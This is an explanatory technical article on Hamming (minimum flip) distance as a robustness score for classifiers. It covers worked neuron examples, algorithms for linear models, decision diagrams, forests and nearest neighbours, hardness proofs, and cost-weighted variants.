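# Hamming distance as a measure of classifier robustness

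## What the count measures

A classifier is a function that assigns a description of something to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter takes an email and outputs "spam" or "legitimate", and a digit recogniser takes a scanned image and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. The items in the description are called features, such as whether a certain word occurs in the email or how bright a certain pixel is. A training procedure usually fits the classifier to labelled examples. The resulting classifier can be accurate on new examples of the same kind and still change its output when someone alters a few features of the input.

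An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gives a wrong output. Robustness is resistance to such alterations, and measuring it requires a way to measure their size. One of the simplest is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two inputs of the same length differ. The strings 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2. The mathematician Richard Hamming introduced the idea in 1950, and it became a basic tool in the theory of error-correcting codes. There it gives the smallest number of single-symbol errors that could have turned one string into the other. Applied to a classifier, it gives a robustness score equal to the smallest number of features that must change before the output changes.

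### The definition

The score is easiest to state for a Boolean classifier, one whose features and output each take one of two values, 0 or 1. With n features there are 2^n possible inputs, and the classifier is a function f that attaches a 0 or a 1 to each of them. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, define the robustness of f's decision on an input x as the distance from x to the closest input with the opposite label:

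r(x) = the minimum of d(x, x') over all inputs x' with f(x') ≠ f(x)

Here d is the Hamming distance, and r(x) is the minimum flip count. If f gives every input the same output, no x' qualifies and r(x) is infinite by convention. Otherwise r(x) is a whole number between 1 and n. Shi and colleagues call an input with r(x) = k "k-robust".

This formula doesn't use the correct label, so r(x) measures how stable a decision is, not whether it is right. A misclassified input also has a minimum flip count, and when there are only two classes, the shortest flip corrects the mistake.

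The minimum also runs over every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish this unconstrained setting from settings where explicit rules exclude some inputs or where inputs follow a probability distribution. Suppose one feature of a loan application records that the applicant owns a home outright and another records that the applicant has a mortgage on it. The nearest input with the other label might have both features switched on. Excluding such impossible records can raise r(x) or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, because the minimum then runs over fewer inputs.

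To score a whole classifier instead of one decision, Shi and colleagues average r(x) over all possible inputs, each counted equally, and call the result model robustness:

mr(f) = (1/2^n) × the sum of r(x) over all 2^n inputs x

They also define maximum robustness as the largest value of r(x) that any input attains, for a classifier that is not constant.

The smallest value of r(x) is 1 for every classifier that is not constant, so it is useless as a score. If we turn one input into another with a different label by changing one feature at a time, the label must switch at some step, and the input just before that step is one change away from the other label. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) uses this procedure to probe spam filters. An attacker who has one blocked message and one accepted message needs at most n queries to find a feature whose change switches the filter's decision.

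### A neuron with three inputs

Shi and colleagues give a small example that is easy to work through by hand. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Theirs has three binary inputs, A, B and C, and outputs 1 exactly when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

There are eight possible inputs.

| Input (ABC) | Weighted sum | Output | Nearest inputs with the other output | r(x) |
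|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.00 | 0 | 010, 100 | 1 |
| 001 | −1.05 | 0 | 010, 100, 111 | 2 |
| 010 | 0.95 | 1 | 000, 011 | 1 |
| 011 | −0.10 | 0 | 010, 111 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 1 | 000, 101 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 0 | 100, 111 | 1 |
| 110 | 2.10 | 1 | 000, 011, 101 | 2 |
| 111 | 1.05 | 1 | 011, 101 | 1 |

For the input 110, flipping A gives 010, flipping B gives 100 and flipping C gives 111. The neuron outputs 1 on all three, so no single flip changes the output. Flipping both A and B gives 000, where the output is 0, so r(110) = 2. The input 001 also has a count of 2, and the other six inputs each have a count of 1. The counts add up to 10, so model robustness is 10/8 = 1.25, and maximum robustness is 2.

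Shi and colleagues point out that the neuron outputs 1 when C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or when C is 1 and both A and B are 1. This is a majority vote among A, B and "not C", which explains the pattern. The vote is unanimous for 1 on 110 and for 0 on 001, so two bits must flip to change the output. On every other input the vote is two to one, so flipping one bit can change it.

The count depends only on the neuron's logical rule. A neuron that outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1 has rounder weights but the same eight outputs, so it has the same eight counts. The distance between the weighted sum and the threshold affects r(x) only when it changes the number of flips needed. The sum for 101 is 0.42 below the threshold and the sum for 100 is 0.63 above it, but both inputs have a count of 1.

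Other classifiers on three inputs put a value like 1.25 in context. A classifier that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1 changes its output whenever one input flips, so its model robustness is 1, the lowest possible. A classifier that outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 scores 1.625. On 111, for example, all three inputs must flip to change its output. Its score is higher largely because it outputs 1 on seven of the eight input combinations. A constant classifier is useless, yet its model robustness is infinite. Model robustness therefore doesn't measure quality on its own, and comparing two classifiers makes most sense when they do the same task about equally well.

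### Categories, several classes and continuous values

Most features in practice are not binary. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) extends the definition to categorical features, which take one of several values, and to classifiers with more than two classes. The robustness of a decision is then the smallest number of features that must change to move the input into any other class. Changing blood type from A to O counts as one change, and so does changing it from A to AB.

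One of their examples is a small decision tree that predicts whether a patient is susceptible to a disease from age, blood type and weight. It outputs "yes" for a patient called Susan, who is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight. Lowering her age below 55 changes the answer to "no", so r(x) = 1. If her age stays fixed, both other features have to change, and only some new values work. Blood type O with normal weight flips the decision, but blood type AB with low weight does not. r(x) is the smallest number of features that must change, over all choices of features and new values.

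The same count works for continuous features, such as age or pixel brightness. A decision tree compares each value with a finite number of thresholds, so all ages between two neighbouring thresholds fall into one category. Neural networks generally have no such intervals, so researchers count the features whose values differ by any amount. They call this count the L0 distance; Izza and Marques-Silva use "Hamming distance" and "l0" interchangeably. In a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, moving a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as one change, and so does moving it from 0.50 to 1.

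When inputs are continuous, there is no finite list of them to average over. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) instead averages over a test set, a finite sample of the inputs that the network is supposed to handle. An average over all inputs does exist for black-and-white images, but it measures something different from a test-set average, because almost all possible pixel patterns look like random speckle and the handwritten digits that a user cares about make up a vanishing share of them. The paper also uses a "maximum safe radius", the largest number of features that can change in any way without altering the label. If t changes can alter the label and t − 1 cannot, the radius is t − 1, one less than the minimum flip count.

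### Where the count came from, and its other names

The count began as a measure of how much of a message or an attack an opponent would have to change to get past a filter. Researchers studied this question in the 2000s, mainly for spam filters and network intrusion detectors. Lowd and Meek assigned a cost to changing each feature and looked for the lowest-cost input that the filter lets pass. They called the cost of that input the minimal adversarial cost. When the features are Boolean and all costs equal one, an input's cost is its Hamming distance from the message the spammer would ideally send. This case describes a spammer who wants to add or disguise as few words as possible.

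In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) defined "hardness of evasion" as the minimum number of features that must be changed to evade detection, averaged over attack samples. They counted features without weighting them because the relative effort of modifying different features is often very hard to quantify. If a detector raises the alarm when at least t warning signs are present, a detected attack that shows k of them has to lose k − t + 1. An attack that the detector already misses contributes zero to the average, whereas r(x) is never below 1.

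In *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) treated the count as a property of a classifier's decision function rather than a measure of an attacker's effort, so an engineer could verify it without a model of any attacker. They converted the function into an ordered decision diagram, a graph that tests the features one after another in a fixed order and ends in a label, and used the diagram to check how the classifier behaves. Their case studies came from medical diagnosis and educational assessment, where the person who changes a feature need not be an opponent. Both Shi and colleagues and Ji and Darwiche take the count from this work.

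Research on explaining classifiers arrived at the same quantity separately. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a machine to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might be told that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough. The underlying yes-or-no problem, which they call "minimum change required", is to decide whether changing at most k features of a given input x can alter a given classifier's output. The smallest k for which the answer is "yes" is r(x).

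The author might instead hear that the paper failed because it ran to more than 10 pages in a font below 11 points, whatever else it contained. This is a sufficient reason, a set of features that guarantees the output by itself. The number of features in the set can differ from the flip count. On the input 111, the neuron above has r(x) = 1, but guaranteeing an output of 1 requires fixing two features, A and B.

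Izza and Marques-Silva link the count to contrastive explanations, which are sets of features whose change can alter the prediction and in which every feature is needed. They prove that a set of k features can alter the prediction exactly when an adversarial example exists at L0 distance k, so r(x) is the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. A decision can have several contrastive explanations of different sizes. Susan's blood type together with her weight is one, and her age alone is another, which makes r(x) equal to 1.

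### Bounds from above and below

Finding r(x) exactly means showing that some change of r(x) features alters the output and that no smaller change does. Much of the research on robustness does only one of these. An attack is a search for an altered input with a different output. If it succeeds with d changed features, then r(x) is at most d, though the search may have missed a smaller change. A failed attack proves nothing about r(x). A certificate is a proof that no change of up to k features alters the output, so r(x) is at least k + 1. For the input 110, finding 000 was a successful attack with two changes, and checking all three single flips gave a certificate for k = 1, so r(110) is exactly 2.

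Ruan and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds for neural networks and tighten them step by step. If the computation is stopped early, it returns the midpoint between the bounds as an estimate and half the gap as the possible error. How soon the gap closes depends largely on the lower bound, because a certificate has to cover every set of k features. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 single pixels to check, 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, and the pixels in each set can take any values in their range.

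## How the count is computed, and for which models

One way to find r(x) is to try every single flip, then every pair, and so on. This works for three features, but with hundreds there are soon too many sets to check. Faster methods use the classifier's internal structure, and how much time they save depends on the type of classifier. Computing r(x) is trivial for a single neuron or a decision tree, but no known method is fast in every case for a neural network with several layers, a random forest or even a nearest-neighbour classifier.

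### Linear classifiers

Linear classifiers, including logistic regression and naive Bayes, compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as the neuron with three inputs does. Flipping a feature changes the sum by that feature's weight, whatever the other features' values, so a greedy rule computes the count exactly.

When the output on x is 1, Barceló and colleagues score each feature by how much flipping it lowers the total. The score is the feature's weight if the feature is now 1, and minus its weight if the feature is now 0. They then flip features in descending order of score until the total drops below the threshold, and r(x) is the number of flips. When the output is 0, they score each feature by how much flipping it raises the total.

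On the input 110, the neuron's total is 2.10 and the threshold is 0.52. Flipping A lowers the total by 1.15, flipping B by 0.95, and flipping C from 0 to 1 by 1.05. The order is therefore A, C, B. After A flips, the total is 0.95 and the output is still 1. After C flips as well, the total is −0.10 and the output is 0. The rule stops at 011 after two flips, so r(110) = 2.

Flipping the features with the highest scores first requires the fewest flips. Flipping any k features lowers the total by the sum of their scores, and the top k have the largest possible sum. So if flipping the top k doesn't change the output, flipping any other k won't either. If the total still hasn't crossed the threshold after every feature with a positive score has been flipped, the classifier is constant and r(x) is infinite.

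Under this rule, spreading a linear classifier's weight over many features raises the count. Suppose the total exceeds the threshold by 10. If every available flip lowers the total by 1, the output changes after 11 flips, but if flipping one feature lowers it by 12, the count is 1.

### Decision diagrams and trees

An ordered decision diagram can represent rules that no weighted sum can express. The neuron's rule is a convenient example because its counts are already known. Its diagram tests A and then B. If both are 1, the diagram ends in the leaf "1", and if both are 0, it ends in the leaf "0". If they differ, it tests C and outputs 1 when C is 0.

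The method for computing r(x) on such a diagram comes from *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers*. The calculation can start at the leaves and work upwards. Every node gets a value, the fewest flips that lead from that node to a leaf with the other label. A leaf whose label differs from f(x) has value 0, and a leaf with the same label has value infinity. At every other node,

r = min(r on the branch x takes, 1 + r on the other branch)

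because following x's own branch is free and leaving it costs one flip. The value at the top node is r(x). For the input 110, the calculation runs like this:

| Node | Branch that 110 takes | Other branch | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | leaf "1": ∞ | leaf "0": 1 + 0 | 1 |
| B, after A = 1 | leaf "1": ∞ | node C: 1 + 1 | 2 |
| B, after A = 0 | node C: 1 | leaf "0": 1 + 0 | 1 |
| A | node B, after A = 1: 2 | node B, after A = 0: 1 + 1 | 2 |

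The answer is 2 again. Tracing the ties back down the diagram gives all three nearest inputs with the other output: 000, 011 and 101.

Each node needs one addition and one comparison, so the number of operations grows in proportion to the size of the diagram, however many inputs the diagram covers. Two paths lead to node C, but the method computes its value only once. This works because features tested above a node are never tested again below it, so the node's value doesn't depend on the path taken to reach it.

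Barceló and colleagues prove that the same calculation works for any diagram that tests each feature at most once per path, even if different paths test the features in different orders. If a path could test a feature twice, the calculation could go wrong. For example, a diagram might output 1 when A is 0 and otherwise test A again, with a leaf "0" on the branch for A = 0. No input reaches that leaf, since A cannot be both 1 and 0, so the classifier is constant and r(x) is infinite, but the recurrence would return 1.

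Decision trees usually satisfy the condition, or can easily be trimmed until they do. The method is also simpler to describe for a tree. For each leaf with the other label, it counts the tests on the leaf's path that x fails, then takes the smallest count. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), which examines how hard explanation problems are for many types of model, found no computational advantage for ordered trees, where the tests follow a fixed order, over unordered ones.

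Sometimes a user wants more than the count, such as the smallest change that also meets another condition. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) presents a query language for such requests, and minimum change required is one of its many queries. Some of the others are NP-hard even for a single tree, so the implementation uses a general-purpose solver. It evaluates queries within seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features.

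Most classifiers have to be converted into diagrams first, and this step can take most of the computation. Even for a single neuron the conversion is NP-hard, and Shi and colleagues cite an algorithm whose diagrams can have on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. Whole-number weights make it much easier, because all combinations with the same running total after a given feature can share a node. If W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, the diagram has on the order of n × W nodes. Real-valued weights can be scaled up and cut off after a few digits, but the counts are then exact only for the rounded neuron, which may classify some inputs differently from the original.

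For a single neuron, the greedy rule is enough. Diagrams become worthwhile when neurons feed into other neurons. Shi and colleagues turn each neuron into a logical circuit, connect the circuits the way the neurons are connected in the network, and merge the result into a single diagram-like structure. If this structure stays small, r(x) can be computed quickly for any input.

### Random forests

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. The count is easy to compute for a single tree, but a flip that changes one tree's vote may not change the others, or may change some of them in the opposite direction. Ji and Darwiche therefore convert the whole forest into one logical circuit before counting.

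The computation starts with the condition under which each tree votes for a given class. These conditions are combined using a sorting network, which is a fixed arrangement of comparators that puts any list of numbers in order. A comparator takes two values and outputs the larger and the smaller. When the values are only 0 and 1, the larger is "a or b" and the smaller is "a and b", so a sorting network for bits is a circuit of "or" and "and" gates. If the bits are the trees' votes, sorted with the 1s first, the fourth output is 1 exactly when at least four trees voted for the class. With eight trees and two classes, that output is 1 for exactly the inputs on which the class wins or ties.

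With three or more classes, a class can win with fewer than half the votes, so Ji and Darwiche compare the classes in pairs. Among n trees, class i has at least as many votes as class j exactly when the number of trees that voted for i plus the number that did not vote for j is at least n. A sorting network can check this condition too, and class i wins or ties when the condition holds against every other class.

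The next step turns the circuit into decision graphs in which a path may test a feature again only against values that are still possible. This conversion is the costly step, and Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on how long it can take. Once it is done, they can derive the "complete reason" for a decision in time proportional to the size of the graphs. The complete reason is a condition built only from the feature values that the input actually has, and it is both necessary and sufficient for the decision. For Susan, the patient from the earlier example, it reads:

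over 55 and (blood type A or overweight)

The count is computed from this formula. A single feature value has a count of 1, since changing the feature breaks it. An "and" breaks as soon as one of its parts breaks, so its count is the minimum of its parts' counts. An "or" breaks only when all its parts break, so its count is the sum of theirs. The count for Susan's formula is min(1, 1 + 1) = 1, reached by changing age.

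Adding the number of changes needed to make each part of an "or" false is only correct if the parts share no features. For example, changing A alone makes "(A and B) or (A and C)" false, but addition would give 1 + 1 = 2. Ji and Darwiche's conversion rules out such sharing, which is one reason it is computationally demanding. The formula also contains only values that the input has, so a change can make a part false but cannot make a false part true.

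The diagram recurrence is a special case of the min-and-sum rule. At a node that tests A, the decision is safe if it is safe on the branch x takes and either A keeps its value or the decision is safe on the other branch. The rule takes the minimum for the "and" and the sum for the "or", which gives min(r on x's branch, 1 + r on the other branch).

When features have more than two values, breaking the complete reason shows which features to change but not always what to change them to. Ji and Darwiche use a more detailed formula, the "general reason", to list every shortest change with its new values.

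### Neural networks and solvers

The merged circuit of a neural network is often too large to build. When it is, a satisfiability solver can be used to analyze one decision at a time. The solver takes a logical formula and either finds values for its variables that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

Shi and colleagues describe the formula for a network with binary inputs and neurons that output 0 or 1. It has variables for the features of an unknown input x' and for the output of every neuron. The formula requires each neuron's output to match what its inputs produce, x' to differ from x in at most k features, and the network's output on x' to differ from its output on x. The formula can be satisfied exactly when r(x) ≤ k.

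The smallest k for which the formula has a solution is r(x). It can be found by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, or by binary search, which needs eight calls to the solver for 256 features if the network is not constant. For the three-input neuron at 110, the formula for k = 1 has no solution, because the neuron outputs 1 on 110 and on all three inputs that differ from it by one bit. The formula for k = 2 has three solutions, so r(110) = 2.

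If the solver finishes, it finds either a solution, which is a successful attack, or a proof that no solution exists, which is a certificate for k. Modern solvers often finish quickly even on formulas with very many variables, but their running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

### Why some models are hard

That worst case is probably unavoidable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Can at most k flips change the output?" is in NP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, because the altered input serves as the proof. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm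 for any one of them would yield one for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

Barceló and colleagues prove that minimum change required is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks whose neurons form successive layers. They show that a fast algorithm for it would also yield one for vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices that includes at least one end of every edge.

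The translation turns a graph into a network with one binary feature per vertex, where 1 means that the vertex is in the set. Each edge between u and v gives the condition "u or v", and the network outputs 1 exactly when all these conditions hold. Ordinary neurons can compute any formula of this kind, and building the network takes polynomial time. If x is the input in which every feature is 0, the network outputs 0, because the empty set covers no edge. Changing the output to 1 requires switching on the vertices of a cover, so r(x) is the size of the smallest vertex cover. For a triangle, it is 2.

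The proof needs only a few layers, so the problem is already hard for shallow networks. A finer analysis by Barceló and colleagues looks at how the difficulty grows when k is small compared with the network, and restricts the precision of the weights. Under a standard type of unproved assumption about circuit classes, the problem is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

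The problem is also hard for distances that don't count features. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that finding an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type in which each neuron outputs its weighted sum or zero, whichever is larger. Their result covers L1, L2 and L∞ distance, among others. They also show that, under another standard assumption, choosing weights that make such a network robust on even one input is harder still. Those weights must make every altered input within the given distance fail, whereas an attacker needs only one that works.

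The claim that r(x) is at least k means that no set of fewer than k flips changes the classifier's output. A single counterexample refutes this claim, but there is no obvious short proof that it holds. Problems of this kind form the class coNP, and Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether r(x) ≥ k is coNP-complete for classifiers given as logical formulas.

Their proof uses formulas that list alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (not A and C)". Deciding whether such a formula f is true for every input is a well-known coNP-complete problem. Let f have n features, add one new feature L, and consider the classifier "f or L". It outputs 1 whenever L is 1. It can output 0 only if f is false somewhere, so it is constant exactly when f is always true. A finite count can never exceed the number of features, here n + 1. Asking whether r(x) ≥ n + 2 is therefore the same as asking whether f is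 always true. (Shi and colleagues set the bar at n + 1, which is one too low: a classifier that outputs 1 when at least one feature is 1 reaches that value on the all-ones input without being constant. The theorem survives the correction.)

A list of alternatives is also about the simplest classifier that a person might write by hand, such as "block the message if it contains these two words, or if it contains that one and comes from a new sender". Decision sets and decision lists, which are made of such if-then rules, look simpler than decision trees. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* calls the "stark contrast" between them and trees perhaps its most striking finding. With a plain list of blocking rules, the count is easy to compute for getting an accepted message blocked, because it only requires finding the rule that the message comes closest to satisfying. Getting a blocked message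 accepted is harder to analyse, because every rule must be broken at once, and the rules may overlap, or a change that breaks one may help satisfy another. A tree has a leaf for each outcome, so both directions are equally easy.

### Voting ensembles and nearest neighbours

The vertex cover argument also explains why random forests need the elaborate treatment above. A graph with m edges can be encoded as a forest that has, for each edge between u and v, a three-leaf tree that votes 1 if u or v is 1. The forest also has m − 1 single-leaf trees that always vote 0. A majority for 1 therefore requires all m edge trees to vote 1, so the count on the all-zeros input is again the size of the smallest vertex cover.

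In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) systematically work out what makes voting ensembles hard, building in part on earlier results for majority votes among trees. Minimum change required is NP-complete for ensembles of trees and for ensembles of linear classifiers, but takes polynomial time for a single tree or linear classifier. The problem stays hard even when the members have constant size, as the forest of edge trees illustrates.

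The count is easier to compute with fewer trees. An input ends up in one leaf of each tree, so it is enough to go through all combinations of leaves, discard the contradictory ones, and count how many features of x would have to change to reach each of the rest. If each tree has 16 leaves, three trees give 4,096 combinations and a hundred give about 10^120. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of trees, but that number is in the exponent, and Bassan and colleagues give evidence that this can't be avoided in general. They recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter.

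For linear classifiers, by contrast, an ensemble of two is enough to make the problem NP-complete. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a target t. Each number has a binary feature that is 1 if the number is selected. One linear classifier checks that the sum is at least t, and the other checks that it is at most t. An ensemble that outputs 1 only when both conditions hold accepts exactly the selections that add up to t. Starting from the empty selection, the output can change only if such a selection exists, so even deciding whether r(x) is finite solves the subset sum problem. The greedy rule fails because a flip that brings the sum closer to meeting one classifier's condition moves it further from meeting the other's. Hard cases require large numbers, however. If the weights are small whole numbers, a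 table of all reachable pairs of totals solves the problem, for much the same reason that such weights keep a neuron's diagram small.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are a more surprising case because they have no trained weights. To classify an input, they find the k stored examples closest to it and take the majority label. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) prove that when the features are binary and closeness is measured by Hamming distance, deciding whether a given number of flips can change the label is NP-complete for every odd number of neighbours k, including k = 1.

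The proof is another reduction from vertex cover, this time through a puzzle about flipping the columns of a matrix. A direct construction for k = 1 shows the idea. It has one feature per vertex and one spare feature. A single stored example has label 0, and all its features are 1. Each edge has a stored example with label 1, in which the edge's two ends and the spare feature are 0 and every other feature is 1. The all-zeros input x is closer to the edge examples, so its label is 1. Switching on a set of features makes the all-ones example the nearest exactly when the set contains, for every edge, at least two of the three features that are 0 in that edge's example. The spare feature and a smallest vertex cover together form a smallest such set. A triangle's smallest vertex cover has two vertices, so r(x) is 3.

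With real-valued features and Euclidean distance, by contrast, the corresponding problem takes polynomial time for any fixed k. For k = 1, the points closer to a given stored example than to any other form a region with flat sides, and finding the nearest point in that region is a routine optimisation problem. Binary features restrict the search to the corners of a cube, which makes it much harder. The problem is also NP-complete for real-valued features with L1 distance, so binary features aren't the only source of difficulty.

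These are all worst-case results, proved using classifiers designed to be difficult. In experiments with k = 1, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues used satisfiability and integer-programming solvers to find explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of stored examples. NP-completeness rules out a guarantee of speed on every input (unless P = NP), but it is little help in predicting how long the computation will take for the classifiers people train.

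### The average over all inputs

Model robustness is the average of r(x) over all 2^n inputs. With 256 binary features there are about 10^77 inputs, too many to handle one at a time even if each one is easy, so Shi and colleagues handle them in layers.

Let h_1 be the set of all inputs with output 1. Let h_2 be the inputs in h_1 that stay in h_1 after any single flip, so their count is at least 2. In general, h_k contains the inputs in h_(k−1) that stay in h_(k−1) after any single flip. These are exactly the inputs with output 1 and a count of at least k.

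For the neuron with three inputs, h_1 is {010, 100, 110, 111}. Only 110 has all its single flips inside this set, so h_2 is {110}, and h_3 is empty. The three inputs in h_1 but not in h_2 each have a count of 1, and the one input in h_2 has a count of 2, so the counts add up to 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The same procedure for the inputs with output 0 also gives 5, with 001 as the only input with a count of 2. The model robustness is therefore (5 + 5)/8 = 1.25, which matches the value found earlier.

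The algorithm stores each set as a diagram-like circuit instead of listing its inputs. It gets the circuit for h_k from the one for h_(k−1) by fixing each feature in turn, once to 1 and once to 0, and joining all the results with "and". In the type of circuit that Shi and colleagues use, counting the members of a set takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The procedure can stop as soon as a layer is empty, and the last nonempty layer gives the maximum robustness for that output, together with all the inputs that attain it. A single "and" is quick to compute, but each layer needs a long chain of them, and the circuits can grow exponentially as they are joined.

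Shi and colleagues prove that the part of the average that comes from inputs with output 1 is PP-hard to compute. The class PP contains NP, and a typical PP problem is to decide whether at least half of all inputs satisfy a formula, which in effect requires counting solutions instead of finding one. For the proof, they take a formula f, add a new feature L, and consider the classifier "f and L". Every input with output 1 has L = 1, and flipping L changes the output, so each of these inputs has a count of exactly 1. Their counts add up to the number of solutions of f, so computing this part of the average is enough to count those solutions.

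A satisfiability solver looks for one solution at a time, so it suits computing r(x) for a single input but cannot directly produce the exact average. Shi and colleagues conclude that solver-based methods for single decisions will scale to larger networks than exact methods for the average. For a network too large to compile, the realistic option is to estimate the average by computing r(x) for a sample of inputs. The meaning of that estimate depends on where the sample comes from.

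## What equal weighting assumes about features

The minimum flip count goes up by one for each changed feature, whether the feature is a pixel, a blood type or a word in an email. One objection is that some features matter more than others, whether because they strongly influence the model's output, because they are hard or unlikely to change, or because changing them alters what the input means to a person. Equal weighting makes assumptions about how hard features are to change and how much a change affects meaning, but not about how strongly features influence the output.

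### Influence, difficulty and meaning

Weighting each change by importance would count a feature's influence twice, because r(x) already reflects it. A feature that the classifier ignores never appears in a shortest change, and the greedy rule for linear classifiers flips the features with the highest scores first. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) found the same pattern in trained models. In the small changes that reversed the decisions of randomised ensembles, highly predictive features changed a lot and unimportant ones hardly at all.

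The difficulty of a change is a fact about the world outside the model. Random error is the cleanest case. Suppose each feature i has a probability p_i, below one half, of containing an error, and errors in different features are independent. The most likely combination of errors that changes the output is then the one with the smallest sum of

log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

over the features that flip. If all the p_i are equal, every flip adds the same amount, so the most likely combination is one with the fewest flips. Equal weights are exactly right in this case, which is also the standard starting point in coding theory. They can mislead when error rates differ. On the neuron's input 110, flipping any two features changes the output. If A is wrong once in 100 records and B and C are each wrong once in five, the chance that exactly B and C flip is about 4%, compared with 0.16% for exactly A and B.

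An altered input fools a classifier only if its original label is still correct. In a hospital record, changing the day of admission doesn't change the correct diagnosis, but changing a biopsy result may, and Hamming distance counts each as one change. Researchers who work on images and text usually use a distance to approximate whether two inputs look the same. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this makes little sense for tables. In their example, a fraud detector sees the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. It is unclear what it would mean for a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone to be "imperceptible", but the switch does cost the fraudster something. They conclude that attackers should be limited by cost instead of similarity.

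### The cost-weighted count

Let c_i(a, b) be the cost of changing feature i from a to b, with a cost of zero for leaving it alone. The cost-weighted count is

r_c(x) = the minimum, over all inputs x' with f(x') ≠ f(x), of the sum of c_i(x_i, x'_i) over all features i

If every change has a weight of 1, the weighted count equals the ordinary count, and the pairs AB, AC and BC tie at 2 on the neuron's input 110. If changing A has a weight of 5 and changing B or C has a weight of 1, the pairs total 6, 6 and 2. The weighted count is then still 2, but only changing B and C achieves it.

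*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) represents the costs of changing each categorical feature as a matrix, with one entry for every pair of old and new values. An infinite entry marks an impossible change. For example, anyone can switch to a gmail.com address, but new users cannot get one at rr.com. Because the costs in the two directions can differ, r_c is not always based on a mathematical distance, which must be the same from x to x' as from x' to x.

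Adding a feature can be easier than removing one. A spammer can add harmless words to a message but may need to keep the words that sell the product. Suppose the neuron's features can only switch from 0 to 1. The inputs 110 and 001 both have an ordinary count of 2. The only possible change to 110 gives 111, where the output is still 1, so its weighted count is infinite. Switching on A and B in 001 also gives 111 but changes the output, so its weighted count is still 2. *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers* (2016) allows for milder versions of this asymmetry by giving every feature one weight per unit of increase and another per unit of decrease.

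The patient Susan shows how far apart the two counts can be, and why the costs depend on the source of the change as well as on the features. Her ordinary count of 1 relies on lowering her age, which she can't do, and the only alternative includes changing her blood type. If the costs describe what Susan can do, r_c(x) is infinite. If they describe the errors a typist could make, age may be as easy to change as any other feature, and the ordinary count of 1 is the more useful warning.

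How hard a feature is to change can also differ from person to person. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, discuss a loan applicant who could qualify by either earning $5,000 more or staying in their job six months longer. Waiting is the easier option if the raise would take six months of gruelling work, but not if the applicant needs credit now and can move to a better-paid job at once. An exploratory survey in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) likewise found that participants seemed to judge some of the suggested changes by how burdensome they would personally find them.

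*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) estimates the difficulty of raising a feature from data instead of by asking people. It bases the estimate on the share of people who still have a higher value. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves that share, from 10% to 5%, and the logarithm of the ratio has size 0.69. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile gives only 0.11. This reflects the idea that gains are harder near the top, but it has a problem that Barocas and colleagues raise for every scale based only on training data. One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, although neither figure measures what the applicant would have to do.

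### The same information in different encodings

Even with equal weights, Hamming distance depends on how an engineer encodes the input. Suppose a model sorts age into four groups: under 30, 30 to 39, 40 to 54, and 55 or over. The engineer can store the group as one category, or use a one-hot encoding, which gives each group its own bit and sets exactly one bit to 1. A third option is to use one bit per threshold, for "at least 30", "at least 40" and "at least 55".

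| Encoding of age | 25 to 35 | 25 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One category | 1 | 1 |
| One-hot | 1000 to 0100: 2 | 1000 to 0001: 2 |
| One bit per threshold | 000 to 100: 1 | 000 to 111: 3 |

The people and their ages are the same in every row. When age is encoded as one category, a move from 54 to 55 counts as much as a move from 20 to 90, while a move from 41 to 53 isn't counted. With threshold bits, larger moves count for more, but the count also depends on where the thresholds lie.

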